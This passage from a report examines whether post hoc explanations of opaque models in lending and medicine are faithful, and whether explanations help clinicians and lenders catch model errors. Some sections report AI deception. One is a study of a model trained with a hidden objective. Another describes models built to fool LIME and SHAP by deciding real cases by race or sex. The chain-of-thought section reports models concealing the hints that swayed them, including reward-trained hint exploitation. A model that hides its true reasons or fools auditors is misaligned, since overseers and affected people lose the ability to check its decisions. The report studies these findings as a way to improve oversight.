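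The organisers would count the shortcuts each group found and the clean models it wrongly flagged. If reviewers found 70 of 100 planted shortcuts by testing alone and 85 by testing and inspection together, without many more false alarms, hospitals would have a good reason to pay for both. If inspection raised the total only to 71, hospitals would do better to spend the money on more tests.

In the 2025 paper *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's inner workings and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model, and it failed. With one model and four teams, the result is suggestive at best, and it doesn't separate how much examining the model helped from how much searching its training data did.

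Planted shortcuts may also be easier to find than natural ones. In a second study, both groups could review models that hospitals are about to adopt and record where they expect each one to fail. Researchers could then compare these predictions with patient outcomes over the following year.

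## Do explanations show how a model really decided?

Reviewers who inspect an opaque model usually look at post hoc explanations of its outputs, because the model may contain millions of numbers. If these explanations are often wrong, inspecting them adds little to testing, and a lender that copies them into its refusal letters may give applicants false reasons.

### Heat maps, LIME and Shapley values

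A heat map colours the parts of an image that mattered to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. The pixels with the largest values appear as bright spots. A variant called Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as a blank image gradually turns into the real one. Another, called Grad-CAM, uses one of the network's last layers to score larger patches of the image.

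LIME imitates the model in the neighbourhood of a single case. For a refused loan applicant, it makes many altered copies of her record, runs each through the lender's model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, give the quantity that LIME minimises. If *f* is the lender's model, *g* the weighted sum and *x′* an altered copy, it is

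Σ π(*x′*) × (*f*(*x′*) − *g*(*x′*))² + complexity of *g*

The factor π is larger for copies closer to her record, so *g* has to match the model best for people like her. The complexity term limits how many facts *g* uses. The weights in *g* serve as the explanation.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. In a loan decision, the members are the facts about the applicant, and the earnings are the gap between her score and a reference applicant's. A computer starts from the reference applicant, swaps in the real applicant's facts one at a time, and records how far each swap moves the score. The order can make a difference, so the Shapley value of a fact is its average effect over all possible orders. For fact *i* out of *n*, it is

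φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* is a set of facts already swapped in, |*S*| is the number of facts in it, and *v*(*S*) is the score after those swaps. The sum covers every set that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*. With 20 facts there are more than half a million such sets, so SHAP, the best-known software for this calculation, usually estimates the sum from a sample of them.

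### One refusal with two principal reasons

Suppose a lender's model gives 40 risk points for a short credit history, 30 for high card use, and 30 more for having both. The lender refuses anyone with more than 50 points. An applicant with both problems scores 100, so she doesn't get the loan.

If the lender compares her with an approved applicant who has neither problem and scores 0, the calculation goes like this:

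| Order of swaps | Points for history | Points for card use |
|---|---|---|
| History first | 40 | 60 |
| Card use first | 70 | 30 |
| Average | 55 | 45 |

Her short history is the principal reason. But the lender could instead compare her with an approved applicant who has an equally short history, low card use and a score of 40. Swapping in her history then doesn't change the score, so history gets 0 points and card use gets the whole gap of 60. The lender would now name card use in the letter, although the model and her record haven't changed.

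Both calculations are correct, but an applicant who reads only that card use was the principal reason can't tell which comparison the lender made. She may also not realize that the model is very sensitive to her credit history, even though it received zero points. If her history were long, her score would fall from 100 to 30 and she would get the loan.

Lenders explaining a refusal can choose which applicants to compare the refused applicant with. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposed deriving the reasons for a refusal from Shapley values calculated relative to a reference applicant. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, note that the official interpretations of the US rule on refusal letters describe comparisons with applicants who narrowly passed and with all applicants.

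Sudjianto and Burakov found a case like the invented one in simulated credit records. The applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and was using 53 percent of her revolving credit, such as credit cards. Her late payments contributed most to the gap between her score and those of a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. When she was compared with passing applicants whose payment histories were more like hers, and who used 27 percent of their revolving credit on average, her use of revolving credit contributed most.

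One fix is to score related features together. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a borrower's balance, credit limit and percentage used as one block, because changing only one of them would create an impossible record. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions, and that scores for groups of features can avoid the problem. In the invented refusal, a group containing both history and card use would get all 100 points when compared with the problem-free applicant, regardless of order. The applicant would get a more stable answer but learn less about what to change.

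Even with a sensible comparison, Shapley values explain only the score. Sudjianto and Burakov separately measure how much a fact reveals about default once the lender knows everything else. Late payments and high card use may both reflect the same financial trouble, so card use may add little information even if it counts heavily against the applicant in the model. A letter that named card use would then explain the score correctly but give only a weak justification for it.

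### Heat maps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on the model at all. They took trained image networks and replaced the learned numbers with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output. After each step they drew a new heat map for the same picture. A network full of random numbers has learned nothing, so its heat map should look quite different from the original.

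The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. The maps from plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM did change, so those methods passed the test. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers had randomised several groups of layers, people could still make out the shape of a bird in its map, but the map no longer matched the original on which pixels counted for or against the answer.

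In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels. Such a network can only guess the label of a new image. Guided Backpropagation still produced maps that highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

This is probably because some of these methods mostly trace edges. The researchers ran an edge detector, which uses no trained model, and its pictures looked strikingly like some of the heat maps. So a heat map that neatly outlines a lung may impress a radiologist only because the lung has a clear outline.

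A heat map that passes these tests depends on the model, but it may still not accurately show how the model decided. In the COVID-19 study, heat maps correctly highlighted the left-right markers on X-rays, but the convincing evidence that the networks relied on them came from swapping the markers and rerunning the networks.

### Explanations built on unrealistic records

Many of the altered records that LIME and SHAP rely on describe people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years in the same job. Slack and colleagues used this weakness to disguise how their models decided. Each model contained a detector that separated real records from altered ones. The model decided real cases purely by race or sex and applied a harmless rule to the altered records.

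The researchers tried this on data about 6,172 Florida defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The loan model judged real applicants by sex alone, but LIME ranked the loan rate as a percentage of income first in 91 percent of test cases. On the other two datasets, LIME ranked the harmless decoy first every time.

SHAP was harder to fool. With one decoy, the models kept race or sex from ranking first in 84 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. With two decoys, which the researchers tried only on the defendants and communities datasets, this fell to 67 and 71 percent. The models built to fool SHAP also matched the intended biased decisions in only 75 to 91 percent of test cases, presumably because their detectors made mistakes.

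A dishonest firm could copy the trick, but the weakness also affects honest firms. An ordinary model learns from real records, so its outputs for people who could not exist are partly accidental, and the explanation relies partly on those outputs. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack, but a supervisor could have caught these particular models with a simpler check. They decided real cases entirely by race or sex, so comparing approval rates for men and women would have exposed the loan model.

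### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method on the same output, and 21 had seen methods disagree. One described a refused loan for which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against the refusal in another.

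The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One model, a neural network, used seven facts about each defendant to predict whether their COMPAS risk score would be high or low. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of these facts tended to run in opposite directions for several defendants. On news stories, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words.

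For photographs, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored whole regions of the picture or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Some disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. Suppose LIME were run only on copies of the refused applicant's record with at most one problem fixed. It would give history 70 points and card use 60, the amounts her score would fall if she fixed each problem alone. Her Shapley values against the problem-free applicant were 55 and 45. All four numbers are right, but a lender would be wrong to treat them as rival measurements of the same thing.

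The lender still has to choose something to put in the letter. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, mostly experienced users of these methods, pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose SHAP in 66.7 percent of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input in 7 percent. About a third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were about how well the explanation matched their intuition.

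Intuition is a poor guide for finding faults. A doctor choosing between two explanations of the pneumonia model would probably have rejected the one in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, even though it described the model correctly. Fourteen participants said they met disagreements between explanations in their own work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb, and only two said they would try to measure which explanation fitted the model better.

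*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training the model so that explanation methods agree more often. That would make it easier to choose between methods, but agreement doesn't prove they are right, and disagreement can be a useful warning. Slack and colleagues found that models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an inspector who ran both might have noticed that something was wrong.

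### What an attribution cannot tell you

Some of these problems would remain even if the software worked perfectly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers someone who uses an explanation to answer a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether its output changes when one input changes slightly. Sensitivity is how often the person says yes when the correct answer is yes, and specificity is how often they say no when it is no. Someone who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on both, and any other way of guessing also gives scores that add up to 1.

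The theorem applies to methods with two properties. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on reference data. And if the model simply adds up separate effects, each input's score must depend on that input's effect alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For any such method, if the model could be any of a wide range of flexible functions,

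specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In other words, the person can't be sure of doing better than guessing. The proof works because the scores depend partly on how the model treats the reference data, which may be very different from the applicant's case. Any score for one of her inputs is therefore compatible with any behaviour of the model near her case. In the invented refusal, credit history got 55 points or none, depending on the reference, while the effect of lengthening it was always 70 points.

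The theorem describes the worst case, and it doesn't apply to simple models such as weighted sums. A bank's model might be far from that worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the explanations to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all.

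When researchers used SHAP and Integrated Gradients to predict how a model's output would change if an input changed, the methods did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images. The Shapley values still divided up each score correctly, but a refused applicant is likely to read them as predictions of what would happen if an input changed.

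Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly, by changing the input many times and watching the output. Suppose ε is the smallest change in the output that matters, δ is the range over which the input varies, and *L* is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With *n* random tries, a simple test never gives a false alarm and has

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (*L* × δ))ⁿ

If *L* is 1, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, five tries give a sensitivity of 92 percent. The number of tries needed rises steeply when several inputs have to change together. For ten pixels where a watermark appears, the researchers calculate that a sensitivity above 90 percent takes about 20,000 tries. A computer can easily run that many, but an X-ray may have millions of pixels, so somebody has to suspect the watermark first to know which pixels to check.

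### Reasons that language models write themselves

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may include evidence and comparisons of alternatives, so a doctor or loan officer could easily take it for a record of how the model reached its answer.

Researchers can check this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and honest reasoning should mention it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had made a difference, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

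Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another put the answer in tags that looked like an answer key. The hints pointed to wrong answers, and the models switched to those answers in 10,276 cases. Young used two methods to score whether the reasoning in these cases acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case. The second used a keyword search, then had a panel of three language models judge the cases the search left unclear. The table gives the share of cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint, for six of the models.

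| Model | Keywords, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

The results depend heavily on the choice of judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models on one measure and seventh on the other. DeepSeek-R1's rate is also far higher than the 39 percent in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the hints in the newer study were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge accepted more things as an acknowledgement. A hospital should therefore not treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of a model.

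How often models acknowledged the hint also depended on its type. They did so in 79.4 percent of cases when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but in only 53.9 percent when it was presented as a professor's opinion. The professor's opinion is closer to clinical use, where a doctor might mention a suspected diagnosis and the model might repeat it with a page of medical reasons, without disclosing that the suggestion had influenced it.

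People who see only the final answer learn even less. A rough keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it found a mention in 93 percent of the reasoning and none of the final answers. Young calls this suppression, but the models had been told to select one option, and any short answer leaves out most of the reasoning.

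*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention planted cues significantly more often than other models. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Tests with planted hints can reveal only the influences that researchers plant. A model's explanation may mention the hint and still leave out another influence. Young describes another approach, in which Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same after an edit, it probably didn't depend on the part that changed. The answers depended on the written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

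### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also study a network's internal activity directly. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites this activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers look at which inputs activate a feature and name it accordingly, for example "refusal". They can then strengthen or weaken the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. This experiment tests the model itself, so it provides better evidence than a picture that only looks right.

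*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes some successes. For instance, a tool called Sieve improved a language model's performance on tasks that needed regular expressions, a notation for searching text, by adjusting features related to them. But changing one feature often affects several behaviours, and the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features can also appear to control the same behaviour, and there is no agreed way to decide which of them does.

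The names given to features inside a model can also be wrong. In one experiment that Lee and colleagues cite, a refusal feature found in chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text. They also imagine a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors. A neuron active whenever the text mentions a doctor might represent the profession or the sex, and it would be impossible to tell which from the training data. Testers face the same problem when a hospital's mark appears on every diseased scan.

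Researchers can now establish that a particular part of a network affects a particular behaviour on the inputs they have tried. They can't yet give a complete account of why a large model reached a decision. In medicine, this research has helped to find faults, such as the tissue-sample models that record which laboratory produced an image. A hospital would need more than these research findings to approve a model.

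Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a network's internal workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Suppose a developer says that one feature in its X-ray software responds to collapsed lungs and not to the chest drains used to treat them. The hospital could try to disprove this by digitally erasing the drains and checking whether the feature stays active. It could repeat the test on images from another hospital. If the claim held in both tests, the developer should also be able to predict in which new images the software will miss a collapsed lung.

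### What would count as proof

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) doubt that post hoc explanations can ever meet such a standard, for much the same reasons that Rudin objects to imitations of opaque models. They would rather have experts in each field verify how well systems perform.

Narrower claims about a model can still be proved without describing all of it. If a lender's model uses ten yes-or-no facts, a computer can run all 1,024 combinations and determine exactly which changes would have reversed a refusal, even if nobody understands the model.

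It is harder to decide what a claim such as "this was the main reason" means. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a lender adds 60 risk points for missed payments, whether on a loan, a card or both, and 40 points for high card use. An applicant who has missed payments on both and has high card use scores 100.

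| Reason given | Score with only this problem | Score with only the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Missed loan payment | 60 | 100 |
| High card use | 40 | 60 |

Sufficiency measures how close the score stays to 100 when only the stated reason is kept. The missed loan payment does better than card use on this measure. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the stated reason is removed. Here card use does better, because removing the missed loan payment changes nothing while the missed card payment remains.

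Shanklin and colleagues conclude that an evaluator has to specify what the explanation is meant to show about the model, which comparisons would test that, and how to combine the results. They apply this to a US bank's proposed method for choosing the reasons in refusal letters. The purpose of the letters and the rules on their content support some of the bank's choices but don't settle others.

A testable reason for refusing a borrower might be that her card use raised her risk score more than any other fact did, compared with approved applicants who had equally short credit histories. An auditor would need those applicants' records and the version of the model that made the decision. The auditor could then replace each fact about her with the same fact about them and see which replacement lowered her score most, leaving out combinations that no real person could have. It would also help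 to test the lender's explanation software on a model built to use a single known fact, because if the software misses that fact, it can't be relied on for the real model.

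## Do explanations help people judge a model's advice?

An explanation of a model's advice is useful to a doctor if it helps the doctor accept more of the good advice or reject more of the bad. An explanation can describe the model accurately and still fail to do this. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have written rules that rely on people being able to use explanations to judge advice, and researchers have tested that assumption in many experiments, mostly with clinicians.

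### Advice that a doctor can review

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. The software must meet four criteria:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
- It works from medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
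- The developer intends the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on it.

The FDA issued its non-binding guidance on these criteria, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 6 January and replaced it with a new version on 29 January. To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, which patients it suits and what inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and validated it, including the data and the results of any clinical studies. For each patient, the output should flag gaps such as missing or unexpected values. The FDA also recommends putting the most useful information first, so that doctors aren't overloaded.

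The FDA doesn't think a doctor can properly review software's advice in an emergency. Its reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, which the FDA expects to get worse when time is short. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can therefore be exempt from device regulation, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't. In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the law firm Cooley criticizes the FDA for supporting its concern with a single 2004 article from an aerospace institute. Newer evidence, some of it described below, supports the concern better.

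The main relaxation is for software that gives only one recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer a list of options to qualify for the exemption. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington, another law firm, points out that the FDA hasn't said how developers should decide when that is the case.

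Developers can meet the FDA's review criterion largely by supplying information. Some may need to test whether clinicians can use that information, but the FDA doesn't ask them to show that clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers a wider range of systems, including those that score borrowers. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the right competence, training and authority. For credit scoring, these duties have also been postponed until December 2027.

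### A model that judged patients by their age

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who worked in 13 US states according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. A model gave its own rating, and a random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas it had used.

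For three of the cases, the researchers used models they had deliberately biased. One rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted bone instead of lung, because low bone density is a sign of age.

| Model's advice | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Accurate model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

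The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by about eleven percentage points, and the heat maps recovered only about two of them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia even though the highlighted areas were plainly outside the lungs. These heat maps revealed the fault, so clinicians can't have missed it because the explanations were inaccurate. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour suggests that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating as well as the explanation itself. A sentence saying that the model had relied on the patient's age might have worked better than highlighting over the collarbone.

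The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another experiment, in which heat maps added little. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy on their own, 87.7 percent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a heat map. The last gain was not statistically significant.

### Pairing people with an equally good model

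If a model is much more accurate than its user, any explanation that persuades the user to agree will make the user's decisions more accurate, even if the user has learned nothing about when to trust the model. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this problem in earlier studies that seemed to show explanations helping. In each study, the model alone would have done better than the person and the model together.

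They therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. On the beer reviews, workers alone were right 82 percent of the time and the model 84 percent. Workers who saw the model's answer and its stated confidence were right 89 percent of the time. When the words behind the model's answer were highlighted, workers were right 88 percent of the time.

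In none of the three tasks did explanations make people significantly more accurate than the model's stated confidence alone did. With the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. With the book reviews, explanations instead helped people reject wrong answers. Most of the model's mistakes on those reviews were easy for people to spot by themselves.

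The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer when the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve, perhaps because doubting an answer doesn't show which one is right.

### Doctors and language models

Language models can write out a medical argument, which a doctor might find easier to check than a heat map. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

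Part of that advantage may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it didn't. In an analysis of only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 94.0 percent with the reasoning and 89.6 percent without it, a difference that was no longer significant. This analysis leaves out some of the cases where AI support mattered most, so it may understate the benefit.

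Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors, but their other figures don't support this well. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning adopted its diagnosis 30 percent of the time, compared with 25 to 31 percent for those who saw only the diagnosis. A third group, who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, followed a wrong first choice 63 to 80 percent of the time.

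A model's citations seem easier to check than its reasoning, since a doctor can read the source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

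The physicians also rated whether each source supported the AI's answer. The table shows what they did when they disagreed with the AI and either they or the AI was right.

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

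The groups in the second row are small, and the researchers didn't assign the ratings at random. A physician who was already starting to agree with the AI's answer may have been more willing to see support for it. Paying attention to the sources was still sensible, because the AI was right on 93 percent of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 66 percent of the others. But it failed in the rarer cases where a source seemed to support a wrong answer.

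Laypeople are easier to mislead than physicians. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) compared how 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with AI help. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that explanations written by a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when the AI was wrong. These were the largest effects of any explanation in the study. If we read the figures as percentage points, laypeople would gain on average from any AI that was right more than about 62 percent of the time (21 / 34), but patients it misdiagnosed would be worse off than without it.

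The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Physicians deferred more to the AI if they saw its answer before forming their own.

### How much automation bias costs

Training doctors to use AI critically doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. They were free to consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors who got unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning. Those who got recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment,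 the gap between the groups was 14 points.

Experience only partly protects people from wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to win the readers' trust. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced.

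These experiments measure how people respond to a model's errors, which researchers made unusually common. The harm in a clinic also depends on how often the model is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists agreed with it in 93 of those 120, but in 81 of those 93 they had also been wrong without its help. Only the other 12 readings changed from right to wrong.

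Doctors may also be more careful with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* checked specialists' notes for signs that they were adopting a chatbot's content, and couldn't reliably tell the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests the doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show how they would have handled a serious error in its advice.

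### Loan officers, borrowers and drivers

Bansal and colleagues list an experiment in which people predicted loan defaults with help from a model that explained its predictions. On a scale where people alone scored 0 and the model alone scored 1, people with the model's help scored 0.68, so they would have done better by copying its predictions. Chan's experiments, described earlier, also suggest that people deciding on loans may avoid explanations that could reveal discrimination.

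Neither experiment involved refused applicants, who have to decide whether to dispute a decision rather than whether to follow advice. They can check the facts themselves but are less able to judge the rule. Going by the results for laypeople in the dermatology study, a fluent defence of a bad rule might convince them.

Someone supervising an automated car has no time to read an explanation, so they have to learn the system's limits beforehand. In 2018, Victor and colleagues tested on a track whether telling drivers about these limits prevents crashes. Drivers supervised a car that drove itself reliably until it headed for an object in its lane. Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it, and neither reminders to watch the road nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented this. These drivers apparently expected the car to deal with the object.

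The operator in the fatal Uber crash had been looking at a phone, but other drivers do take over in time. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found that people took over sooner when the situation was urgent, they weren't holding a device, they heard or felt a warning, or they had already practised a takeover.

### Why people miss errors, and what helps

Checking an explanation takes time. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that some clinicians rushed through a study that asked them to work with a model's explanations. A busy doctor has little reason to check a model's advice if checking it takes as long as making the diagnosis.

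Users often can't check a model's claim at all. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify. Xu says that when a user lacks the knowledge to test a well-written argument, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

Explanations are therefore most likely to help when the user knows the subject and the explanation points to something they can check independently, such as a test result in the patient's record. It also helps if the user forms a view before seeing the model's. A hospital could have its software hide the advice until the doctor has entered a diagnosis, though this would slow routine cases.

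Doctors may also benefit from knowing which cases to check. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The traffic light showed them which recommendations to doubt but didn't explain why. It could do harm if the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT and a wrong recommendation got a green light.

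### Doubts about the human in the loop

Many firms respond to concerns about AI by keeping a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the model's outputs before anyone acts on them. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, thought this review was less important than firms retaining overall accountability.

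Their doubts make sense for models that are already accurate. Suppose a model is right in a share *a* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but wrongly overrides a share *o* of its correct outputs. Together they are right in this share of cases:

*a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The reviewer improves on the model only if *c* / *o* is greater than *a* / (1 − *a*), where *a* is the model's accuracy, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *o* is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, the reviewer must correct errors at more than 19 times the rate at which they spoil correct outputs. A reviewer who corrects half the errors but spoils 3 percent of the correct outputs would lower accuracy from 95 to 94.7 percent.

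The physicians in the citation study didn't meet this condition. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that the AI alone answered 644 of the 736 questions correctly, or 87.5 percent, compared with 82.6 percent for the physicians using it. The physicians gave the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, and a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. Their correction rate was about three times their override rate, but it had to be seven times as high for them to match the AI alone.

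Other trials had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two trials of GPT-4 by Goh and colleagues and a newer one by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. In the newer trial, 70 clinicians used AI as a first or second opinion, and both arrangements improved on conventional resources. But none of the three trials showed that doctors with AI clearly outperform AI alone.

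These trials probably underestimate the value of human reviewers, because the doctor and the model work from the same written case. On a ward, the doctor can examine the patient and ask about a symptom that nobody recorded. Human review is more useful when the reviewer has information that the model lacks, and much less useful when a clerk approves hundreds of decisions from the same data the model used.

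A lender can test whether its staff catch mistakes by secretly mixing known errors into the cases they check, as airports do when they show baggage screeners images of fake weapons. If the staff approve most of those errors, the lender shouldn't count their review as a safeguard.

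## Do duties to explain make firms answerable?

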